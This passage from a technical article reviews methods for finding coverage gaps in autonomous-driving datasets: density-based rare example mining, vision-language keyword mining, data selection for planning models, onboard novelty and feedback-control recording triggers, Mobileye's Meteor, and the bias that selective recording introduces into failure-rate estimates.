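| Often misses | Small objects, exact positions, movement | Anything the tracker lost, visual details without a suitable function |
| Why it may wrongly find nothing | True matches rank too low | Strict threshold, reversed relation, missing track |
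| Result | A ranking without a natural end | A definite list that software can count |

Programs are more convenient for comparing two datasets because they return a definite list of matches, so engineers can run one script on both datasets and divide the counts. For a situation that is easy to recognize but hard to define, such as a confusing construction site, a search by description or example is a better start. Both approaches require someone to think of the situation first, unlike methods that look for rare objects in sparse parts of the embedding space.

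Engineers can compare the results of the two methods to estimate how many examples both missed. Suppose a program finds 30 wheelchair users in the assessed set, an embedding search finds 25, and 15 are in both lists. The search found half of the program's 30, so if the two methods miss examples independently, it also found about half of all the wheelchair users in the set, and the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 40 different wheelchair users, so about ten are missing from both. The estimate is too low if the methods tend to miss the same examples, as they probably do with distant people whom the tracker loses and the encoder can't recognize.

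## Choosing which scenes to label: rare example mining

Rare example mining needs no query, unlike a search by example or description. Software estimates how densely the embedding space is populated around each unlabelled object, and people label the objects from the sparsest regions. In an early controlled test at Waymo, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues examined whether such labels improve a model (*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, 2022).

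### Rare vehicles within a common class

The model was a 3D detector, which draws boxes around road users in the point cloud from a laser scanner (lidar). Label counts are little help in finding gaps in its training data, because a hatchback, a fire engine and a flatbed trailer are all labeled "vehicle". About 96% of the vehicles in the data measured between 3 and 7 m along their longest side, so a detector can score well on average and still fail on the rest.

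The method has six steps:

1. The researchers train a detector on the labelled pool.
2. They run it over the labelled and unlabelled pools. For each predicted box, software takes the matching patch of the detector's internal feature map and keeps the highest value of each feature. These values form the object's embedding.
3. Principal component analysis compresses the embedding to 10 numbers.
4. A normalizing flow, trained on these embeddings, estimates the density around each one.
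5. Software ranks the unlabelled objects, lowest density first. One version also removes objects that are merely hard to see.
6. People label the top-ranked objects until the budget runs out, a model labels the remaining ones, and the researchers retrain the detector.

The budget is measured in tracks, where a track is one road user followed through a recording. People label each track as a whole because labelling tools work that way.

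### Density from a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly stretches and squeezes the embedding space until the embeddings are distributed like a standard bell curve. The density of a bell curve is known exactly, so the density of the original embeddings follows from how much the network stretched the space at each point. If f moves an embedding x to the position z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula is

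log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here p(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and the determinant is the factor by which f enlarges a tiny volume around x. Training adjusts f to maximize the average log p(x) over the data. An object's rareness score is −log p(x).

Suppose each embedding were a single number, and the network mapped both a saloon car and a low-loader to z = 1, where the bell curve has a height of 0.242. The saloon comes from a crowded region, which the network stretched by a factor of 3, so its density is 0.73. The low-loader comes from a sparse region, which the network squeezed to a tenth of its width, so its density is 0.024. Their rareness scores are 0.3 and 3.7, but would be equal without the second term of the formula.

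In earlier work, flows applied directly to image pixels often gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to pixel patterns that have little to do with meaning, and avoid it by applying flows to the detector's features instead.

As described, the flow learns from both pools together, so it measures how rare an object is in all the recorded traffic, not in the labelled pool alone. If a fifth of the unlabelled vehicles were snow-covered and no labelled one was, snow-covered vehicles would form a dense region and rank low for rarity, despite being a clear coverage gap. This problem couldn't show up in the experiment, because the researchers split their recordings at random and both pools contained the same mix of traffic. Engineers whose pools differ could fit one flow to each pool and look for objects that are common in the unlabelled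 pool but rare in the labelled one.

### Rare objects and hard objects

A crane lorry in plain view 15 m away causes epistemic uncertainty because crane lorries are rare, and more examples can reduce it. A car almost hidden behind a bus is common but hard to detect. It causes aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with more examples because the sensor data don't contain enough information.

The usual way to find uncertain objects mixes the two. It trains several detectors from different random starting points and measures how much their confidence scores for the same object differ:

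v = (1/N) · Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)²

Here sⱼ is the score from detector j, s̄ is the average score, and N is the number of detectors, which is 5 in the Waymo experiments. If five detectors give an object scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, the variance is 0.17. If all five give it 0.9, the variance is zero. Both the hidden car and the crane lorry can produce a high variance.

To separate them, Jiang and colleagues keep only vehicles that are less than 50 m away and have more than 200 lidar points. They apply this filter to either the variance or the flow's density ranking. A crane lorry 80 m away fails the test but may pass later in the recording. If it does, people label its whole track, including the distant part. Small objects may never return 200 points, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 10 for pedestrians.

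### Results on the Waymo Open Dataset

The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 recordings of 20 seconds each. The researchers used a random 10% of its training recordings as the labelled pool and withheld the labels of the other 90%. Each selection method could then obtain human labels for 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those withheld. The detector labelled the remaining objects.

The table gives the detector's average precision for vehicles, computed over its boxes ranked by confidence. SearchAD uses the same measure for image searches. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the volume the two share, divided by the volume they cover together) is at least 0.5.

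| Tracks chosen for human labelling | All | 3–7 m | Over 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.350 |
| Random | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Highest variance among detectors | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| Worst detections, judged by the true labels | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.341 |
| Largest predicted boxes | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.498 |
| Highest variance, hard objects removed | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.478 |
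| Lowest density | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.483 |
| All tracks labelled | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.602 |

Choosing by density raised the score for vehicles over 7 m by 0.133, compared with 0.005 for random choice. It also raised the score for smaller vehicles slightly more than random choice did. Labelling the detector's worst failures did worse than random choice in every column, even though this method had access to the true labels, so difficulty is a poor guide to what a detector can learn.

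Large vehicles made up 13.7% of the tracks with the highest variance, compared with 2.6% of the random ones, but the score for large vehicles was no better. Removing hard objects raised the share to 24.6% and the score to 0.478. Presumably many of the large vehicles in the unfiltered selection were too distant or hidden for the detector to learn much from them. Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the tracks selected by density ranking, or about 388 tracks.

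Choosing the largest predicted boxes gave a higher score for large vehicles than the flow did (0.498 against 0.483), which is unsurprising because size was the stand-in for rarity here. However, this rule did worse than random choice on vehicles of ordinary size. The flow improved both groups without anyone deciding in advance that size mattered.

The researchers got their best results when a stronger model labelled the remaining objects. Without new human labels, this approach scored 0.419 on large vehicles. Adding human labels for 1,268 tracks chosen by density, with hard objects removed, raised the score to 0.571, while the score for 3–7 m vehicles barely changed (0.910 and 0.909). The paper doesn't report results for random selection with the stronger model, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the way the tracks were chosen.

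With twice the budget, the detector scored 0.612 on large vehicles, slightly above the 0.602 of a detector trained on all the labels. But under a stricter test that required boxes to have an intersection over union of 0.7, it scored 0.415 on large vehicles, compared with 0.458 for the detector trained on all the labels. On the rarest 5% of vehicles, the scores were 0.126 and 0.178.

With 10% of the tracks labelled, choosing pedestrians by density scored 0.060 on the rarest 5%, and choosing at random scored 0.038. This comparison is biased towards the density-based method, because the flow's own density estimates also determined which pedestrians counted as the rarest 5%.

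### Differences that the detector ignores

A detector learns features that help it find and measure boxes. If two objects have the same features, the flow gives them the same density, however different their roles in traffic. A police car with its lights flashing has nearly the same lidar shape as an ordinary saloon, so a lidar detector may learn similar features for both, although other drivers must treat them differently. Compressing the features to 10 numbers can remove further differences. As with Content Search, an object that the detector misses, such as a ladder lying on the road, is never ranked.

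*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), from the robotaxi company Cruise, uses information from outside the detector to find rare images. A vision-language model describes the unusual road users in each camera image, and a second language model reduces the description to keywords. Each image is scored by the rarity of its least frequent keyword, so one "trolley train" among many cars is enough to mark the image as rare. Using the same split of the Waymo data and a 3% budget, Ye and colleagues compared this score with a baseline that they call by the name of Jiang and colleagues' density-based mining method. For vehicles at least 8 m long, average precision was 38.0% with keywords and 27.1% with the baseline. Over all vehicles, the two were almost equal, at 63.0% and 62.5%.

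However, Ye and colleagues describe their version of the older method as an ensemble of five detectors and don't mention a flow, so their result is evidence about detector-based scores and only indirectly about density estimation. They also found that the ensemble favoured large vehicles and gave low scores to uncommon vehicles of normal size, such as a small dump truck or a detached trailer. Keywords caught these, but the vision-language model also made mistakes, and once described a yellow wall as a yellow truck.

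The two scores complement each other. To combine them, Ye and colleagues chose every example for which no other example scored higher on both, then repeated this with the rest. For pedestrians no taller than 1.4 m, average precision was 21.6% with the combination, 18.7% with keywords alone and 15.2% with the ensemble alone.

### From single objects to whole scenes

Greer and Trivedi (2024), in *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, also avoided the driving model's own features. They clustered CLIP embeddings of whole scenes to identify novel ones and generated text to explain what set these apart. Perception and planning modules may be uncertain about different scenes, so selecting scenes independently of both modules can help both. The clustering isolated novel scenes in two real-world datasets, but this does not show that labeling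 them improves a model.

*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (Tsujimoto, 2025) measured how much mining rare objects improves 3D detection on nuScenes. An image detector cut out the objects, CLIP computed their embeddings, and two outlier tests picked candidates. A vision-language model then captioned the candidates, and the software discarded common kinds such as cars. In the main comparison, every 3D detector trained on 20% of the data. Mean average precision over ten classes was 43.3% when that 20% was chosen at random and 44.0% when half of it was mined scenes. Training on all the data gave 56.3%, so the mined scenes closed about a twentieth of the gap between random selection and the full dataset.

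Naming the wanted classes in advance worked better. With bicycles and motorcycles as targets, the mean rose to 44.7%, with bicycles rising from 7.5% to 11.2% and motorcycles from 31.1% to 34.6%. Naming construction vehicles didn't help, since the vision-language model often confused them with trucks. The weak result for unnamed rare objects may be partly due to one of the two outlier tests, which measures distances in a t-SNE plot, an unreliable guide to outliers. Tsujimoto did not compare the method with other selection methods.

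### Gains for planning models

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several ways of choosing training data for planning models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car. They trained a planner on 1,000 ten-second clips, then used each method to add clips from a pool of 31,539. Before the additions, the planner scored 72.0 out of 100 on a metric that combines nine measures, including collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort.

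| Clips added | Random | Most uncertain | Coreset | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

Coreset fills gaps by nearest-neighbour distance, choosing clips that are spread as far apart as possible in the feature space so that every clip in the pool has a chosen one nearby. It reached the same score as random choice with a fifth to a quarter as many clips. Choosing the clips on which the planner was most uncertain did worse than random choice, as it had for Waymo's detector.

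MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, doesn't need an embedding to form its groups. In this experiment, it grouped the clips by city. It then estimated how much the score would rise with n clips from a group, using a curve fitted to small trial runs:

ΔU(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

A group can contribute at most a points, and τ determines how quickly additional clips lose value. Suppose group A has a = 4 and τ = 500, and group B has a = 10 and τ = 5,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.008 points, and the first from B adds about 0.002. After about 690 clips from A, the next one is worth no more than the first from B, and the software starts taking clips from both. In the experiment, the software began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh, and turned to Las Vegas only when the others were nearly exhausted. A count of missing scenes can't produce this order, because it doesn't measure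 how much each kind of scene helps the model.

Within each group, MOSAIC ranks clips by the planner's score on them. When the researchers ignored the groups and added the clips with the lowest scores, the planner did about as well as with full MOSAIC, up to 800 clips. Failure was a useful signal here, unlike in the Waymo experiment. A plausible reason is that a planner can learn from examples not to leave the road, but more examples can't restore the lidar points missing from a hidden car.

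Selecting spread-out scenes helps less when the pool is already well chosen. On Navtrain, a collection that emphasises dense traffic and complex manoeuvres, Coreset beat random selection by only 0.4 to 0.7 points at the three budgets in the main comparison. All these scores are averages over a test set, so they don't show whether the planner improved in any particular rare situation.

### Embeddings against metadata

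Weather, time of day, speed and position come with every recording and take almost no effort to use. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested how much embeddings add to this information. Their method, SEAD, chooses the first 10% of nuScenes by light, weather, braking and turning. In later rounds, it selects the clips in which the planner's features for road users and the map change most from frame to frame, and keeps only the longest stretch of each in which another road user is close.

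With 30% of the data, chosen by the full method, the planned path deviated from the driven one by 0.61 m on average, compared with 0.78 m for a random 30% and 0.70 m for all the data. Selecting by metadata alone gave 0.67 m. Adding feature changes as a criterion reduced the deviation to 0.65 m but raised the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.31%. Adding close encounters as well lowered both, to 0.61 m and 0.21%. At 20% of the data, metadata alone gave the smallest deviation, 0.65 m compared with 0.73 m for the full method. Some of these differences may be noise, and nuScenes is a weak test of planning.

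SEAD's rule also favours clips in which a lot changes. A clip of a stationary car facing an unfamiliar obstacle barely changes from frame to frame, so it would rank low even if the labelled data contained nothing like it.

*Diversity Without Labels* (Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) takes its embeddings from a general vision model that was not trained for driving. Its software, CoreDNA, compares how strongly the model's neurons respond to each image with how they respond across the whole dataset, and condenses the differences into as few as two or three numbers per image. It then chooses images whose numbers are far apart. Using a general model avoids the driving model's blind spots, but the selection may reflect differences that don't matter for driving.

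In tests of CoreDNA, a planner trained on all the driving data scored 80.5, on the same kind of scale that Dimlioglu and colleagues used. With a tenth of the data, the planner scored 65.4 when scenes were chosen at random and 67.0 when CoreDNA chose them. With half the data, the scores were 78.9 and 78.6. When CoreDNA also used the car's speed, acceleration and heading, the score with half the data rose to 80.0. On street video for other tasks, taking frames at regular intervals was hard to beat when 10% to 30% of the data was kept, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

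Hindel and colleagues also examined 5,265 earlier training runs on image classification, segmentation and depth estimation, using five datasets, three of which show street scenes. Among runs with equally large training sets, they found a correlation of 0.31 between how well the training set covered the full dataset in their embedding space and how well the model performed. If the relation is linear, coverage accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in performance between such runs. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, since they chose the three numbers used in the calculation to maximize it.

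## Deciding on the vehicle what to record

Engineers can label only what a vehicle has recorded, and no vehicle keeps everything. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025) report in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams* that a car with an automated driving system produces up to 2.5 gigabytes of data per second. That is about 9 terabytes per hour, and most of it shows traffic that the dataset already contains many times over. Reis's group at FZI, a research centre in Karlsruhe, therefore develops onboard triggers that choose what to record while the car drives. When such triggers are used to find coverage gaps, the recordings collected so far are the assessed set, and the passing traffic is the reference set.

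### Selecting before storage

Developers usually record driving data first and select from it later in a data centre. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) argue that even clever selection then comes too late to avoid the cost of storing and sending the data, and that new recordings take a long time to improve a model. They propose selecting data on the car at the moment of recording, an approach they call Fast Data. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

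*FrameScope* (2026) selects camera frames on the vehicle and sends only those to the data centre for labelling. When the car selects 10% of 6,000 frames, it uploads 90.3% fewer bytes than if it sent them all.

Selecting data on the vehicle has two drawbacks. The car's computer has little time, memory and energy to spare, as *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out, so the encoder must be small or fast. Engineers also can't go back to scenes the car discarded when they have a better encoder or a new question, as they could with logs stored in a data centre.

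### Two kinds of trigger

A data-intrinsic trigger returns true or false based only on the incoming data. It may apply a rule to a signal, detect a concept such as snow or a cyclist, or respond to an error, for example when driving software that runs in the background without controlling the car chooses differently from the driver. Volkswagen Group describes a programme for its customers' cars in Europe in which activation of the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver or a sudden evasive manoeuvre can start a data transmission if the customer has agreed.

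Writing such triggers takes time, so the FZI group had a language model write them. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026), an engineer types a request such as "I need data with more than 5 cars", and the model assembles a trigger from ready-made checks. On 35 hand-labelled images, these triggers ran faster than code the model wrote freely but caught only 66% of the wanted images, against 76% for the freely written code. The sample is too small to distinguish reliably between the two methods. Still, missing a third of the wanted scenes is much worse on a car than in a data centre, where a second search could recover them.

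A dataset-specific trigger compares the incoming data with the dataset already collected and returns a score. The score of one and the same scene can therefore change as the dataset grows. Formally, if x is the incoming scene and D the dataset, the two kinds are

T_I(x) ∈ {true, false}  and  T_D(D, x) ∈ ℝ

Reis, Henle and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector trained on last year's data compares new scenes with a dataset, but that dataset is frozen. On the road, the detector therefore behaves like a data-intrinsic trigger and keeps recording the same kind of novel scene until the next software update.

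Some triggers compare a scene with something other than the dataset. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for networks of connected vehicles, measures novelty as one minus the cosine similarity between the current embedding and a running average of the car's earlier ones. Each new observation gets a weight of 5% in this average, so its influence halves after about 14 more. An ordinary daylight road would therefore score as novel after a long tunnel, and snow would score as familiar after some time in a rare snowstorm. This is reasonable for ARGUS's purpose of deciding what to tell other vehicles now, but it doesn't measure what a training set lacks.

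### The novelty score

Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, built a dataset-specific trigger that keeps no stored scenes in memory, only summary statistics. It works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the objects of interest out of a camera image and scales each to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. A pretrained image network, EfficientNet-B4, turns each cut-out into an embedding of 2,560 numbers.
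3. The software calculates how far the embedding z lies from the mean μ of the recorded objects, relative to their covariance Σ.
4. If this score exceeds a threshold T, the car records the image and updates μ and Σ with the new object. Otherwise it discards the image and leaves both unchanged.

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

N(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the embeddings spread in each direction, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the recorded objects vary more. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to ((z − μ)/σ)², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

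The threshold has no natural scale, but if the embeddings followed a normal distribution with this mean and covariance, the average score would be 2,560, the number of dimensions. The thresholds in the experiments run from 2,500 to 30,000, or from about that average to about twelve times it.

The mean and covariance take up the same space after a million recordings as after ten, and the software can update both from running sums. The researchers report 32 images per second on a desktop graphics card, but that speed depends on the small cut-outs. At 256 by 256 pixels, a single update took more than eight seconds, because the embedding is sixteen times as long and the covariance matrix grows with the square of that length.

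### How recording stops

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each embedding has one coordinate. The dataset holds 100 scenes of ordinary road, whose embeddings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The threshold on squared distance is 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations. The car then drives through tunnels, whose embeddings all lie at 5.

| Tunnel scene | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
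|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.0 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Recorded | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each recorded tunnel moves the mean slightly towards 5 and increases the variance, which reaches about 2.5 after the seventh. The eighth tunnel scores below 9, so the car discards it and every later one. A data-intrinsic trigger with the rule "record tunnels" would still record the five-hundredth.

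Under this rule, the car stops recording tunnels once they reach a certain share of the dataset, about 6% here, rather than a fixed number. Starting from 10,000 ordinary scenes, it would record about 684 tunnels before stopping. The threshold does not show whether seven or 684 tunnels are enough to train or test a driving function.

The example also shows a weakness of using one mean and one covariance. Suppose a snow-covered road has its embedding at −4. Before the tunnels, its score was 16 and the car would have recorded it. After seven tunnels, its score is 7.6 and the car discards it, although the dataset contains no snow, because the tunnels have widened the distribution on both sides. With 2,560 coordinates, this happens only when two kinds of new scene differ from ordinary traffic along similar directions, but an engineer can't easily tell when they do. For whole scenes, Reis and colleagues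 are examining mixture models, which describe the data with several bell curves.

A fleet can also record too many similar scenes. If 1,000 cars each keep their own statistics, each records its own seven tunnels, and the dataset receives 7,000 tunnel recordings. The running sums are additive, so a data centre could add them up across the fleet and send the total back to the cars, but the paper tests only a single stream.

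### Effects on a traffic-sign dataset

The researchers tested the filter on cropped images of German traffic signs, with 8,164 for training and 12,629 for testing. To imitate a repetitive stream, they copied the training set up to 16 times and shuffled the result. They then trained a small classifier separately on the images the filter kept, on a random selection of the same size, and on all the images.

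Without copies, discarding 10% of the pictures raised test accuracy from 42% to 44%. With eight copies of each picture, the classifier did at least as well after the filter had discarded more than 90%. But 87.5% of the pictures in that stream were exact repeats, so discarding 90% left 6,531 pictures, equal to 80% of the 8,164 originals. The researchers found this size best at every level of repetition. The filter is good at removing copies, and removing about a fifth of the distinct pictures also helps.

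The copies also make the random selection less effective. A random tenth of the eightfold stream contains only about 4,650 different pictures, because many of the pictures drawn are copies of each other. In real traffic, pictures rarely repeat exactly. Redundant scenes resemble each other to varying degrees, which makes them harder to filter.

Filtering made the class sizes more even, but mostly at settings too strict to be useful for training. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the class sizes divided by their mean, fell from 0.79 to 0.42 under the strictest filter. That filter kept 0.5% of the stream, which with four copies is about 170 pictures, or four per class. Reis and colleagues warn that the classifier's performance collapses when the filter is too strict. When the filter removed 78% of the stream but kept most of the originals, the coefficient was still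 0.77.

### Data collection as a control loop

The novelty score records whatever is unusual, without any target for the finished dataset. The feedback-control paper adds one. It treats the dataset like a room with a thermostat: software estimates the present state, compares it with the desired one and adjusts the intake. For each incoming scene x, the loop runs as follows:

1. An embedding function turns the scene into z = φ(x).
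2. An estimator updates a mean and covariance with z.
3. A value function ψ compares this estimate with the target and gives the scene a probability of being recorded.
4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records the scene if the number is below ψ(z).

Reis and colleagues tried two value functions, both of which depend on d, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The first is

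ψ_C(z) = 1 − κ · exp(−d²/2)

where κ rises from 0 to 1 during a warm-up phase, so that the car records nearly everything at first. After the warm-up, a scene at the mean has no chance of being recorded, a scene one standard deviation away has a 39% chance, and one at three standard deviations has a 99% chance. The second function aims at an even spread within a region of radius r:

ψ_R(z) = exp((d² − r²)/2) if d² ≤ r², and 0 otherwise

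They tested both functions on 6,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve. The first function kept 3,353 points, thinning out the centre without making the spread even. The second kept 877 and came close to an even spread, but it discarded every point outside the region. The formula gives about 877 for r² = 6. If that was the setting, the most unusual 5% or so of the stream, about 300 points, had no chance of being recorded. A rule that makes the dataset look well balanced can therefore exclude the long tail, as the researchers acknowledge.

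The test on a real car used the first function on 1,356 images from 20 minutes of driving. The loop kept 817 of them, a 39.8% reduction. The goal was a dataset with an equal number of images for each count of visible vehicles, and the coefficient of variation over these counts fell 25.9%, from 0.73 to 0.541. Images with 8 to 11 vehicles became less dominant. Images with more than 17 stayed scarce because filtering can't add scenes that the car didn't encounter.

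In this test the "embedding" was a single number, the vehicle count from an object detector. A residential street with ten parked cars therefore gets the same value as a motorway with ten moving ones. The result shows that the loop can even out one known quantity, which a table of counts could also do. The researchers did not train a model on the 817 images, so the effect on driving performance is unknown.

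The loop is also not fully closed, because the estimator updates with every incoming scene, including those that the car discards. It therefore describes the traffic on the road, not the dataset. If tunnels make up 1% of the traffic in the earlier example, ψ_C stays above 99% for them, and the car records the thousandth tunnel as readily as the first. With the novelty score, which updates only with recorded objects, the car would have stopped recording tunnels by then. *From Big Data to Fast Data* calls for each recording decision to feed back into the estimate, but its equations again update the estimate with every scene.

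### Starting from failures: Mobileye's Meteor

Neither FZI method takes into account whether a driving system can handle a scene. Meteor, software from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, starts from the system's failures. It looks for recurring ones and picks training data to fix them. It works in the data centre, on recordings that vehicles have already uploaded. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) mentions daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. The account of Meteor that follows is the company's own.

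Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive explain the method in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). For every piece of driving data, the system stores embeddings of the whole clip, of single frames and of single objects, together with a description of about 120 words and scores for properties such as rarity and visibility. A vision-language model then acts as an analyst:

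1. It examines a failure of the current driving model and forms a hypothesis about the cause. One example is that the model overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden.
2. It writes search queries for similar cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. Software retrieves the clips with the nearest embeddings and ranks them.
4. The driving model runs on these clips. If it does significantly worse on them than on average, the hypothesis stands.
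5. Samples of the confirmed scenario go into training.

Step 4 is the main difference from simply collecting failures. A single failure may come from a wrong label or an odd frame, and training on many such cases teaches the model errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the aim as

min_θ max_s E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ],  with (x, y) drawn from variations of scenario s

θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ is the loss on one example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all data. Suppose a fallen motorcyclist appears in one clip out of a million, with a loss of 5 where the average is 0.1. The clip adds only 0.000005 to the average, so training does little to correct it. The formula above uses the motorcyclist's full loss of 5, unless another scenario has a higher loss.

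The two give a theoretical reason for this concentration in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). Let p be the share of a rare scene in the data, T the number of training steps and d the number of dimensions of the input. The rare scene pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and this adds up to about p·T. Common scenes with more than one correct action push them at random, which adds up to about √(T/d). The model learns the rare scene reliably only when the first exceeds the second, so

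T ≳ 1 / (d · p²)

With d = 100 and a scene that makes up one in 10,000 examples, T is a million. For a scene ten times rarer, T is 100 million. If selection raises the rarer scene's share to one in 1,000, T drops to 10,000. The proof holds for a small network with one hidden layer and for data in which 90% of the examples have two equally correct answers. It is unclear how far the result applies to a real driving model. Mobileye also has an interest in the conclusion that collecting more ordinary data is a poor strategy.

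Neither post reports how much Meteor improved any model. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a driving challenge, describes a smaller version of the idea developed outside the company. A vision-language model tagged 5,258 clips, for example for cut-ins and braking vehicles ahead, and one of the team's two searches looked for clips whose tags resembled the situations in which the team's own model failed.

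Meteor can only start from a failure that a vehicle has recorded, so it cannot investigate a kind of scene that no car has stored. It also depends on describing failures in words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their agent can name, but a fault linked to something like a particular pattern of lens reflections may have no name that a search can use.

### Filling gaps with generated data

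When the search confirms a gap but finds too few recordings to fill it, Mobileye uses Genario to generate photorealistic driving scenes from Meteor's findings. Genario can repeat one failure in daylight, darkness, rain, snow and fog, or with an obstacle of another shape in another place. Mobileye presents the generated scenes as an extension of real data, not a replacement.

Oxa, a British company that makes self-driving software for ports, airports and industrial sites, works in a similar way. In *Accelerating self-driving software development with multimodal search*, its founder Newman describes searching the company's recordings with its own tools and with NVIDIA's Cosmos Dataset Search. If a search finds too few examples of something, such as a white forklift in dense fog, Oxa creates more with NVIDIA's Cosmos generative models, simulation and digital copies of real sites. Newman gives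 no measurements either. An empty search is also weak evidence that the data contain no forklift in fog.

Reis, Henle and colleagues are sceptical of generated data as a source of rare events. Their ratings of the three sources are:

| | Real driving | Simulation | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and reproducibility | poor | good | good |
| Cost and scalability | poor | good | good |
| Coverage of rare events | limited | poor | poor |
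| Accuracy | good | limited | poor |

They argue that simulators and generators need real data as a reference or for training, and reproduce rare anomalies badly. They offer no experiment to support these judgements, and their group works on collecting real data. But the dependence on real data is real. A generator can produce a white forklift in dense fog by combining two things that are common enough for it to have learned. If it has never received an example of a load sliding off a lorry, it has to invent the movement, and the driving model will learn that invented movement.

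Generated scenes can also make a gap look closed when it isn't. If an engineer adds 500 generated scenes of forklifts in fog and repeats the embedding search, every real one will have near neighbours, because the search measures resemblance and the generator is built to produce scenes that resemble real ones. A better check is to keep the few real examples out of training and use them to test whether the generated ones helped.

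### What a trigger can't recognise

A trigger can react only to differences that its encoder represents. The traffic-sign filter scores only the objects that the software is set to cut out, and the loop on the FZI car cannot detect fog. These limits also apply when engineers search stored data, but then they can change the encoder and search again.

An encoder may also react strongly to the wrong differences. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tested a novelty score for choosing clips for people to review, such as those showing reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. They used V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta, and trained a small network on unlabelled nuScenes clips to predict a clip's embedding from a copy with half of each image hidden. Clips with worse predictions got higher novelty scores.

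When most of the interesting clips came from other datasets and all the routine ones from nuScenes, the network's novelty score reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for guessing. When both kinds came from nuScenes, it reached only 0.29, against 0.24 for guessing. A score based on the distance to the nearest neighbours did no better, at 0.30. The network had learned to recognise the source of a clip, presumably by camera and colour, and gave clips from other datasets an average novelty of 0.103, against 0.027 for those from nuScenes.

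On a fleet, such a trigger would probably fire constantly in every car with a new camera and hardly ever at a jaywalker in front of a car with an old one. The embeddings did contain the information needed, because a simple classifier trained on 437 labelled clips reached 0.50 on the same test. Using a larger unlabelled dataset did not raise the score, so a few hundred labels may help a trigger more. The test has only 83 clips, 20 of them interesting, and covers one encoder, so the exact figures are uncertain. Pavuluri and colleagues also suspect that averaging over the whole clip hides small or brief events, which would affect other triggers that use one embedding per scene.

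### Distorted frequencies

Selective recording changes how often each kind of scene occurs in the data. That is the goal when collecting training data, but test data is often used to estimate how frequently a system fails on the road. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are tunnels. The system fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 5% of tunnels, so its true failure rate is about 0.15%. A trigger that keeps 1% of the ordinary scenes and all the tunnels leaves 199 scenes with an expected failure rate of 2.6%, about 17 times the true rate.

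If engineers know the probability that each scene is recorded, they can correct this by giving every recorded scene a weight of one divided by its probability. Each recorded ordinary scene in the example then counts as 100. The random draw in the feedback-control loop allows this weighting if the car stores ψ(z) with each recording. A fixed threshold, like the one for the novelty score, doesn't allow it, because scenes below the threshold are never recorded and so can't be weighted.

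Weighting can also give a poor estimate, because the result depends heavily on whether the 99 ordinary scenes include a failure. In nine cases out of ten they include none, and the weighted estimate is about 0.05%, a third of the true rate. If they include one, the estimate rises to about 1%.

A simpler safeguard is to record a small random share of the driving, whatever the trigger decides. This sample keeps the natural frequencies, and engineers can search it for scenes the trigger should have caught. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024), from Mercedes-Benz, describes another way to obtain the frequencies. In this method, which was still in development, production cars reduce their drives to a few abstract parameters and send only these by radio. The company wants to use the parameters from representative driving to estimate how probable each concrete scenario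 is. A developer could then fill the gaps with triggered recordings and take the frequencies from such a model, although the model can contain only the parameters chosen for transmission.

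## Does wider coverage find more faults?

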